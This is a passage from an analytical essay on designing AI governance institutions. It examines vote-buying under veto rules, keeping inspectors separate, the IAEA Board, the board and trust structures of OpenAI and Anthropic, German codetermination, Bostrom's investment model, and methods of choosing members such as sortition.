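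The gap between the price of passing a proposal and the price of blocking one would have been much larger under a 1971 plan for amending the Canadian constitution. An amendment needed the approval of Ontario, Quebec, at least two of the four Atlantic provinces, and either British Columbia with one prairie province or all three prairie provinces. Le Breton and colleagues calculate that a lobby would have had to spend five times its rival's budget to pass an amendment, but only as much as its rival to block one.

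Myerson and Diermeier mainly studied how chambers respond to such rules. They found that a second chamber or a presidential veto can encourage a chamber to create veto players or supermajority rules of its own, whereas members of a single chamber may prefer to hand power to a leader. Founders who expect one veto may therefore get several, because a chamber that makes its own approval harder to win keeps the extra payments, while the other chamber shares the loss if the price becomes too high and the lobby gives up.

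The model assumes that lobbies can see every vote and keep their promises, and that members care about payments but have no view on the proposal. Le Breton and colleagues instead study members who would rather see the proposal pass, which can reduce what the lobby supporting it has to pay. Both models leave out voters who might remove a corrupt member. The prices are useful for comparing charters, but they don't predict what a real lobby would spend.

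### Keeping inspectors apart

Founders can divide information as well as votes. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assume that regulators serve their own interests and may agree to hide what they know about a firm. They show that splitting the monitoring between several regulators can make these agreements easier to prevent.

In an example with invented figures, one inspector examines how a developer secures its model and another tests what the model can do. Each finds a problem that the developer wants to hide. The security inspector's silence is worth $10 million to the developer if the other inspector reports nothing, but only $4 million if the other has already reported a problem. The security inspector doesn't know what the other has found, so $4 million is the most it can ask for and be sure the developer will accept. A reward of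 just over $4 million for honest reporting would then exceed the bribe. A single inspector that did both jobs would know when its silence was worth $10 million, so the reward would have to be much larger.

This result assumes that the regulators hold different information, keep it from each other, and make only offers that the firm would accept whatever it is hiding. An inspector willing to risk a refusal could demand the full $10 million. Inspectors who share an office and a boss probably know too much about each other's work for the split to help.

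*The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) models two monitors, either of whom may be corrupt. One inspects a firm before any accident and the other investigates afterwards. The first monitor has to fear that the investigator will uncover both the firm's carelessness and the bribe. In the model, this makes capture harder and leads to more investigations after accidents.

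Canada made a change of this kind in aviation. Its Department of Transport set safety standards, licensed airlines, ran airports and investigated crashes, until concern about the department's independence led the government to create a separate safety board. This suggests that in an AI body, the executive should approve models and the council should appoint someone else to investigate incidents. However, splitting power could increase bribery. In Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny's 1993 model of corruption, which Hiriart and colleagues discuss, if a firm needs something from several officials, each can demand a separate bribe, and the total may be excessive.

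### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Its General Conference meets once a year and gives each of about 180 member states one vote. The 35-member Board of Governors meets about five times a year and makes most of the important decisions. The Director General runs the staff, including the inspectors, under the Board's control.

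Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each region not represented among the ten. In practice this produces 13 seats. The General Conference elects the other 22 by region.

If everyone votes, an ordinary Board decision needs 18 votes, so the 13 designated states would need five more. The budget and the choice of Director General need two-thirds, or 24 votes, so the 13 could block either without help. But they include China, Russia and the United States, which often disagree.

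Developing countries have a majority in the IAEA's General Conference, but the Conference has much less power than the Board. It approves the Director General's appointment and the budget. It can return a budget to the Board with recommendations, but it can't write its own. It also can't overturn a Board finding that a state has broken its commitments. A group that wanted to control the IAEA would therefore try to control the Board.

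The IAEA can inspect states' nuclear activities under safeguards agreements. The Board's votes on whether states had broken these agreements give some idea of who wins there.

| Board resolution | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran in breach, September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Iran reported to the UN Security Council, February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| Syria in breach, June 2011 | 17 | 6 | 11 |
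| Iran in breach, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 |

Western governments drafted all four resolutions. The one on Syria passed with fewer than half of the Board's members in favour, because abstentions do not count as votes. But the findings rested on the inspectors' evidence and served the IAEA's purpose, so the Western governments' success in these votes is weak evidence of capture.

In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of a breach. The Board may have been lenient because the quantities were small and South Korea cooperated, but South Korea was also an American ally.

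Pressure on Board members can come from outside the organisation. India voted against Iran in 2005 and 2006 while it was negotiating a nuclear agreement with the United States. Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, later said that India's votes had been coerced.

The United States has had less success in controlling the Director General. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which undercut the American case for war. The United States opposed a third term for him in 2005, but dropped its opposition after finding too little support. Yukiya Amano succeeded him in 2009 with exactly the two-thirds of votes he needed, after an earlier round of voting had ended in deadlock. In a leaked cable from that year, an American diplomat reported that Amano had privately described himself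 as firmly on the US side on key strategic decisions. The cable is only the diplomat's account of the conversation, and it does not show that any inspection report changed.

The two-thirds rule and the General Conference's approval make it hard for one bloc to install a Director General. The Director General's independence also depends a lot on the inspectors, because most Board members have no comparable source of information. But this advantage gives the Director General considerable influence over the Board, which is meant to be in charge.

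### Delay, deadlock and deadlines

If all members vote at random, a quarter of proposals pass when the executive and the council must both approve them, compared with half when only one body decides. Requiring both approvals is a useful check on releasing a new model, but it is dangerous when a model needs to be stopped because it makes that decision harder to pass too.

Founders could therefore let either organ order a halt and require both to lift it. On the vote-buying figures used earlier, a developer would have to spend $85 million to be sure of preventing a halt, because it would have to win the vote in both organs. But a competitor could buy a halt for $40 million by winning only the executive's vote. A short time limit on halts that only one organ supports would reduce what the competitor gains.

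A council that meets rarely can also lose control of an active executive. The IAEA Board has no regular meeting between late November and early March, and an AI company might start and finish a training run in that time. The Board can meet sooner, as it did on 16 June 2025, three days after Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites. Three days may still be too long if an AI system is already attacking other computers, so the executive needs some power to act alone. The charter should bar the executive from renewing its own emergency orders, because otherwise it could govern through a series of 14-day halts.

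Splitting power can make capture easier when decisions face a deadline. Facchini and Testa model a lobby that bargains with legislators over a limited number of rounds. Legislators can get more from the lobby if they can credibly refuse a bad offer, but a second chamber uses up time and makes refusal less credible, so the lobby can get its way for less. Testa's *Bicameralism* also lists openings for pressure groups among the drawbacks of a second chamber when time is short.

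An AI body could have this problem if its safety rules expired every December. A few days before the deadline, the executive might send the council a renewal that exempts one developer. The council would have to accept the exemption or lose all the rules. Keeping the old rules in force until the executive and the council agreed on new ones would prevent this. Facchini and Testa find that when time is not short, two chambers can make legislators more accountable, and that chambers with equal powers do this best.

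Facchini and Testa's real-world evidence is weaker than their theory. When Nebraska voted in 1934 to have a single legislative chamber, critics feared that lobbyists would find it easy to influence. Facchini and Testa cite later data that rank Nebraska among the least corrupt American states, but one state's record isn't enough to show that the single chamber is the reason.

### The call from Finland and Norway

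In September 2026, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to consider founding an international body that would write standards, help check that they are followed, and call governments together when AI systems pass certain capability thresholds.

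The signatories do not propose any organs, seats or voting rules. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026), but the comparison does not commit anyone to the IAEA's structure. *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes that governments would also have to negotiate the thresholds. The United States and China were not among the first signatories.

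The power to convene states would need particular care. If the director could declare that a model had crossed a threshold, the director would control the agenda. If the council had to vote on the declaration, a leading state with enough allies could block a meeting where others might criticise its companies.

An AI governance body modeled on the IAEA's Board would reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI. Those seats would probably go to the United States and China, which might persuade them to join. But if each outgoing board chose the next holders, as at the IAEA, the first members could define "advanced" in a way that let them keep their seats.

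Other plans for international AI bodies are not much better at splitting power between an executive and a council. Under Forethought's plan for an Intelsat-style AGI project, the United States would run daily operations and hold the largest share of votes, so the executive and the council would both depend heavily on the US government. The WAICO agreement leaves the chairperson's powers mostly undefined.

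### A network instead of one agency

Some critics would rather not create a central body. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the appeal's demands for testing and shared standards but has doubts about a new institution. He worries most that governments depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies. He wants many countries to build their own capacity to test models, and to connect their institutes through common methods, accreditation and incident reports.

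His model is the internet, where no single organisation is in charge. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries coordinate the numbers that identify networks, and ICANN coordinates other critical identifiers, such as domain names. Security developed in a similar way. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, separate response teams formed for different countries and industries. From 1990, a forum called FIRST helped them share what they learned.

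A network is harder to capture than a single agency because a developer that wins over one institute still faces the others. If two institutes test the same model, one can also expose a false report by the other. Hiriart and colleagues cite earlier work in which competing agencies with overlapping information are useful for this reason. Laffont and Martimort's protection is different because it requires inspectors to keep secrets from each other, so a network that shares its evidence would mostly have to rely on comparing its institutes' reports.

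The internet analogy is weakest where an AI body would need the most power. Networks adopt common technical standards largely because they want to connect to each other, whereas a developer gains nothing from an order to stop training. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. An institute in Nairobi can test a model only if the developer or its government provides access, and either could favour the institutes that gave it the least trouble.

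Komaitis's proposal for accreditation would also raise some of the same questions about seats and votes. The body that accredits the institutes could exclude a critical one, so it would need protection from capture even if it had no power over AI companies. A network of institutes could still supply independent evidence to a small agency with the power to order a halt, which would give the agency's council a source of information besides its own executive.

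## Company boards: shareholders, trustees and employees

Under the White House Accord, committees of the developers' own boards judge whether the developers keep their promises. Whoever chooses a company's directors therefore has some control over how it develops AI and whether it releases a risky model. At most companies, shareholders choose the directors. At OpenAI a non-profit foundation chooses them, at Anthropic a trust and the shareholders each choose some, and German law reserves seats for employees.

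### How shares become seats

In an American company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders usually vote on each seat separately, with one vote per share. Someone who owns 501 of a company's 1,000 shares can therefore fill every seat on a seven-person board, even if all the other shareholders vote against them.

Dual-class shares let founders keep control after they have sold most of the company. If the founders' shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founders have a majority of the votes when they own just over one-eleventh of the shares, or 9.1 per cent. Shares of this kind give Mark Zuckerberg about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta, although he owns less than 15 per cent of the company.

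Cumulative voting helps minority shareholders. Each share carries as many votes as there are seats to fill, and its owner can give them all to one candidate. If S shares vote and there are D seats, the number of shares that guarantees k of those seats is

shares needed = ⌊kS ÷ (D + 1)⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 shares and seven seats, 126 shares guarantee one director. They carry 882 votes (126 × 7). The other 874 shares carry 6,118 votes, which is only enough to give seven rival candidates 874 each. Four directors still take 501 shares, so a minority gains a voice on the board but the majority keeps control.

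On a staggered board, only some directors, usually a third, face election each year. A new majority owner normally has to win at two annual meetings before their allies outnumber the old directors. Staggering also makes cumulative voting less useful to minorities, because shareholders fill fewer seats at a time. In the table, a staggered board of seven is assumed to elect three directors in one year and two in each of the next two years.

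| How shareholders fill seven seats | Shares out of 1,000 that guarantee one director | Annual meetings before 501 shares guarantee four directors |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share, all seats every year | 501 | 1 |
| Cumulative voting, all seats every year | 126 | 1 |
| One vote per share, staggered | 501 | 2 |
| Cumulative voting, staggered | 251 or 334 | 3 |

Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian found in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002) that 61 per cent of hostile takeover targets stayed independent when they had staggered boards that a bidder could not easily get around, compared with 34 per cent of other targets. Companies choose their own rules, so staggering may not explain the whole gap. Staggering would help sitting directors resist a hostile buyer whether they were safety-minded or already won over by an interest group.

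### The OpenAI Foundation's two boards

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. Its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, the Foundation and the company have the same mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

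When OpenAI completed this restructuring in October 2025, the Foundation owned about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every director of the Group and can replace them, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The company could dilute this power by issuing new shares with votes on directors. The certificate terms in the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) restrict the issue of such shares, except for some Class B shares, for example in acquisitions.

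The two boards have mostly the same members. After the restructuring, the Foundation had eight directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. All of them also sat on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that two chief executives, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, were joining both boards. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked for the US government, joined only the Foundation's board and its safety committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer.

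If nobody has left, the Foundation has 11 directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the Group's board. Dismissing a Group director takes six votes, a majority, so those two would need the support of four directors who sit on the board they are judging. The overlap keeps the Foundation well informed about the company, but it removes most of the benefit of having a second board.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states, so they could have challenged the restructuring. Under the original proposal, directors would at best have had to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by campaigners who opposed the plan. The attorneys general obtained stricter terms, which Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, set out in October 2025:

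- On questions of safety and security, the Group's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' profits.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can stop the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the Group's board, and within a year the Foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit there.

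Those two directors, Kolter and Christiano, have more influence on the safety committee than on the full board. The committee had four members in 2025, so if the others have stayed, it now has five, and the two need only one ally to win a vote. Directors can more easily avoid the duty to consider only the mission, because they will usually be the first to decide whether a question concerns safety.

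### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders also began with a public benefit corporation and then added a trust that holds a special class of shares, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that public benefit status allows directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to supply that accountability by choosing directors. Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI.

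Anthropic's trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), says they serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic has announced that recent appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Because the trustees elect their successors, investors can't choose them, but the public has no way to replace them either.

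In early October 2026, the trust was entitled to four of Anthropic's seven board seats but had filled only three. The fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Holders of common shares elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, while holders of preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. If the board split three to three, the chief executive had the deciding vote. So although the trust was entitled to a majority, its three directors could not pass anything the other three opposed.

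Anthropic then changed its share structure to list on the stock exchange. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve collective voting control for its founders. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October, raised a record $81.3 billion and began trading on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The table uses the share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). "General matters" are those put to all shareholders, including the election of directors the trust does not choose.

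| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

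*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also compares the arrangement with that of the New York Times. The company's controlling family elects about 70 per cent of its directors through a separate class of shares, and other shareholders elect the rest.

The founders' 50.1 per cent does not shrink when Anthropic issues more shares, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, and a majority normally decides, so four people can settle most general matters. Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the value of all outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83. That implies roughly 13 billion shares,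 of which four founders together own around 7 per cent.

SpaceX's listing left control with Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic's spreads it among seven people, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* points out. Anthropic's arrangement protects shareholders against one founder acting alone, but less against the founders as a group, who have worked together for years and may agree on most things.

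If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders lose control and the company cancels their and employees' special shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Three remaining founders would be enough to prevent this, and two of the three could direct the majority vote. Once the founders' shares are gone, the board will become staggered, with three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

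Accounts of the trust's power over the board differ. The Tech Portal reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects only three outright and nominates a fourth. The board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control, must consent to the fourth director's appointment or removal. The prospectus's wording allows for such a condition, since it gives the trust authority over a majority of directors "generally".

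If Head Topics is right, the founders could keep the seventh seat empty by rejecting the trust's candidates. The board would then split three to three, and the founders would win if the chief executive still has the deciding vote.

Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, but it exempts companies in which one holder controls the election of directors. The trust's power over the board qualifies Anthropic for the exemption, and The Standard reports that Anthropic is using it to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust's formal control thus lets a founder sit on a committee that may be able to veto one of the trust's choices.

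The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through its directors, who would need a majority of the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) nevertheless describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. It could, for example, act on advance notice. Before the listing, Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, which gave the trust's directors time to object.

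The rules for changing the trust could matter more than any of these powers. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter it without the trustees' consent. loops found no way for shareholders to override the trust in the certificate that applied before the listing, and concluded that any such rule must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

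### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, and employees had to choose sides. The board had six members and full legal control of the company, so four votes were enough to dismiss him. No investor had a seat, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion.

On 17 November, four directors (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned the same day. The directors made Mira Murati interim chief executive and replaced her with Emmett Shear two days later.

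By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Late on Tuesday, less than five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, as chair, and the economist Larry Summers.

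The directors had enough votes to choose who ran OpenAI, but they couldn't make anyone work there. If everyone who signed had left, the board would have controlled a company with about a tenth of its staff, while Microsoft employed the rest. Employees also had a financial reason to oppose the board, because the dispute put at risk an upcoming sale of some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

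The directors' votes still gave them some leverage in the negotiations. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and the new board commissioned an independent review of the dismissal. In March 2024, the law firm WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman then rejoined the board, and three new directors joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat after the crisis and gave it up in July 2024.

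Staff might not defeat a board in every crisis. In this one, a rival employer was ready to hire almost everyone at once, and the directors had not explained themselves well. Directors who had prepared a successor and given staff convincing evidence might have prevailed. Employees can also threaten to leave in support of a board, for example if managers want to release a model that the staff consider dangerous.

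OpenAI's later reforms strengthened the Foundation's legal rights but did not remove this weakness. The Foundation can replace the Group's directors, but employees can still leave, and they still own shares that could lose value in a dispute. The safety committee may be in a stronger position than the 2023 board because it can stop a single release without dismissing anyone, so staff have much less reason to resign.

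### Employees on German boards

German law gives employees seats on the boards of large companies, a system called codetermination. These companies have a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers and approves certain major decisions. Nobody may sit on both. At OpenAI, by contrast, Altman sits on the Foundation's board, which appoints the directors who can dismiss him.

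Employees generally elect a third of the supervisory board in companies with more than 500 employees, and half in companies with more than 2,000. The largest companies have 20 supervisory seats, ten for shareholders and ten for employees. Three of the employee seats go to trade union representatives and one to a senior manager.

Shareholders have more power than employees even when each group has the same number of representatives, because shareholders can decide who chairs the board. If no candidate wins two-thirds of the votes, the shareholder representatives choose the chair alone. When a vote is tied, the board votes again, and if that vote is also tied, the chair has a second vote. Shareholder representatives who vote together therefore win by 11 votes to 10.

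If both sides always voted as blocs, the ten employee representatives would have no voting power. But they need only one shareholder representative to vote with them to win. On a 12-member board where employees hold a third of the seats, the four employee representatives need three of the eight shareholder representatives for a majority.

Employees hold ten of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board and can win a vote with the support of one ally, the state of Lower Saxony. The state holds 20 per cent of the voting rights and appoints two of the ten shareholder representatives. If those two side with the employees, the employees win by 12 votes to eight. A special law also requires two-thirds of the board to approve building or relocating a factory, so seven members can block either. The employees can therefore protect existing factories without the state's help.

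### What minority seats change

*Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, tests whether minority seats make a difference. Until 1994, German stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees generally had to give employees a third of the seats on the supervisory board. A reform abolished this requirement for companies that incorporated after 10 August 1994, but it still applied to most older ones.

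Jäger, Schoefer and Heining compared stock corporations that had incorporated shortly before the reform with those that had incorporated shortly after it. The two groups should otherwise have been much alike, but the older companies had had more time to grow. The reform did not affect limited liability companies, so the researchers also compared older and newer ones from the same years. If a difference between older and newer companies appeared only among the stock corporations, the employee seats probably caused it.

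The study found that employee representation on company boards increased investment. Companies with employee representatives had more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their work. Employees did not receive a larger share of the profits in their pay, and the seats had no clear effect on profitability. Economists had often predicted instead that employees with power on a board would claim more of the profits, and that owners would then invest less.

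With only a third of the seats, employee representatives can't outvote the other board members, so any effect probably came from information and persuasion. They see investment plans early and can tell colleagues whether the managers' claims are true. Owners may be more willing to invest if they expect fewer disputes later. The lack of an effect on pay is less surprising, because German unions and employers negotiate many wages for whole industries, outside the boardroom.

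A Finnish reform had similarly modest results. From 1991, employees in companies with at least 150 workers could claim minority representation on a board or an advisory council. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer found that this right slightly raised productivity and company survival. It had little effect on pay or job quality, and no effect on how many employees quit.

These findings give some support to minority seats on an AI board, but company boards are only loosely comparable. Employees and owners can both gain from a new factory, so better information may help them agree. If a developer would profit from releasing a model that endangers the public, its interests conflict with the public's, and a well-informed minority would still lose the vote. Its members could at least record their objections or warn a regulator, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

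### Bostrom's Open Global Investment model

A company could sell outsiders a large part of itself instead of reserving board seats for them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and that people and governments around the world buy their shares. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them. Bostrom considers this close to how companies already develop AI, and says he does not believe in the proposal very strongly.

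In his example, a single listed company leads the development of AGI. Foreign governments and their citizens may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The company might have several classes of shares, carrying one, ten or 1,000 votes per share. It could place data centres in several countries, which would make it harder for the host government to take over the whole business.

Bostrom's plan relies on property rights because investors and courts already understand them, while a new international body would be untested. If powerful people in many countries own shares, they have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Rival states could share in the profits of AGI instead of racing to build it first. The Intelsat plan for AGI would give the United States 52 per cent of the equity, whereas Bostrom's would let investors decide who owned what, within any limits in its charter.

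Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but thinks most realistic alternatives would give them even less. He compares the plan with a nationalised American project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. For an American project it would be about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake, because the other 95.8 per cent of the world's people would have none.

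This comparison works better for profits than for control. If one investor owned 50.1 per cent of a company and everyone else in the world owned an equal part of the rest, the Gini coefficient would be only about 0.50, far lower than for either of Bostrom's cases, yet that investor could win every vote. To judge whether a group could capture the company, one would have to look at its largest blocs of votes.

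The 20 per cent limit would also need to apply to votes. If investors from one country owned 20 per cent of the shares, with ten votes per share, and all other shares had one vote, those investors would have 71 per cent of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would ideally spread both votes and profits widely. But he also suggests reserving the shares with extra votes for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, which would concentrate control.

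When no shareholder has many votes, a company's managers can control it instead of the shareholders as a whole, as Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They classified 44 per cent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance as controlled by their managers, because no owner held enough shares to challenge them. Small shareholders seldom organise against the managers, for the reasons Olson gave about large groups.

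Investment funds can organise more easily, but they concentrate votes. In *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. If people around the world bought their AGI shares through such funds, a few fund managers could become the largest voting bloc. Bostrom suggests that charities and other institutions could hold shares for people too poor to buy them and let those people decide how to vote. This would spread control more widely, but many of these institutions would have to set up their own elections.

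Broad ownership could also weaken regulation from outside. If a government owned a fifth of an AGI company, delaying a profitable model would cost the government, pension funds and many voters money. Developers would then have allies in many countries when they opposed a safety rule. Bostrom expects shareholders to care about more than profit because AGI could affect the rest of their lives. His argument is more convincing for dangers that threaten everyone than for harm that falls mainly on people who own no shares.

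Anthropic's listing came close to Bostrom's model in one respect, since investors in many countries can now buy its shares. The founders and the trust kept control, so the public gets part of the profits but only a minority of the votes. To follow Bostrom's plan more fully, a company would have to let its outside shareholders elect a majority of the board, which would also remove the protection Anthropic designed to keep investors from overriding its mission.

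## Who picks the members, and influence that needs no seat

Anthropic's trust influences the company mainly by choosing directors. On any governance body, the power to appoint members can matter more than holding a seat, because whoever appoints them may influence many votes instead of casting just one.

Suppose a president appoints ten members of the 15-seat board and picks people who, on their own judgement, will agree with the president 70 per cent of the time. If the other five vote at random, the board will decide as the president wishes in 86 per cent of votes, compared with 50 per cent if the ten agreed with the president only half the time. The president can get this result without giving orders or offering rewards, because the ten members already tend to agree when they make up their own minds.

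An appointer can also gain by leaving seats empty. By law, no more than three of the Federal Trade Commission's five members may belong to the same party, but a president doesn't have to fill the other seats. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, which left only Republicans.

### Appointment, nomination and election

When one official appoints the members, the public knows whom to blame for a bad choice, but a developer needs to win over only that official. Founders can make capture harder by requiring a second body, such as a legislature, to confirm each appointment, although this helps much less if the same party controls both the official's office and the second body.

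A group of companies can also appoint a body's leader. ETV Bharat reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about running SAFA, their planned standards body. They also contacted Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the White House science office. Either might be tough on the companies, but would know that the companies had appointed them.

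If each group nominates its own members, no single official controls the board. However, a group's leaders can nominate loyalists and replace anyone who compromises. Founders could ask each group for three candidates per seat and let a court choose among them, but a group might respond by nominating three people who would all vote the same way.

Elections take the choice away from a group's leaders, but few people vote for the members of a technical body. If 10,000 people can vote and 5 per cent of them do, 251 votes guarantee victory. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, held a worldwide election for five directors in 2000. About 34,000 of the world's hundreds of millions of internet users voted. An executive of the Japanese company Fujitsu won the Asia-Pacific seat, and a spokesman for a German hackers' club won the European one. ICANN soon abandoned direct elections.

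An AI developer could probably mobilise far more than 34,000 voters by putting a notice in its chatbot. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI companies might copy Uber, which has sent political appeals directly to its customers.

### Choosing members by lot

Random selection, or sortition, prevents anyone from choosing friendly members in advance. If 10 per cent of the public strongly favours AI developers and organisers draw all 15 members at random, the chance that these people form a majority is about one in 30,000. If they are 30 per cent of the public, the chance is 5 per cent, which is high for a body with real power. Increasing the membership to 100 reduces that 5 per cent chance to about one in 100,000.

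These figures assume that everyone invited accepts. If the developers' supporters make up 10 per cent of the public, and 40 per cent of them accept but only 5 per cent of everyone else does, they become 47 per cent of the volunteers. Their chance of a majority on the 15-seat board then rises to 41 per cent. Organisers often adjust the draw for age, sex and education, but this may not help unless they also ask people what they think of AI.

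A trial in the London borough of Camden shows how people can select themselves before a lottery. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that over 1,200 residents answered a question about adult social care. The organisers then randomly selected 41 of them, to reflect the borough's population, for three online discussions. Camden has about 210,000 residents, so the lottery covered only the roughly 0.6 per cent who had already chosen to take part. The trial tested digital tools for public debate, not AI regulation.

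Meta paid for one of the largest random panels on AI. In October 2023, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Survey firms recruited them to represent each country's population, and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the discussions. Stanford's involvement made it harder for Meta to steer the participants, but Meta did not have to follow the results.

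In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council, its government convened a smaller panel of 60 residents, chosen by lot, and asked for their views on AI. Their conclusions were advisory, and EU negotiators had already agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

California has made a slightly stronger promise to listen, but to volunteers rather than a random sample. In 2026 it invited every resident to comment online on AI and jobs (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026, *California wants to hear from you*). Participants could also volunteer for live discussions. The governor ordered state agencies to incorporate the findings "to the extent practicable", which leaves them to decide what is practicable. Because participation is open, a company or union can also encourage its own people to take part.

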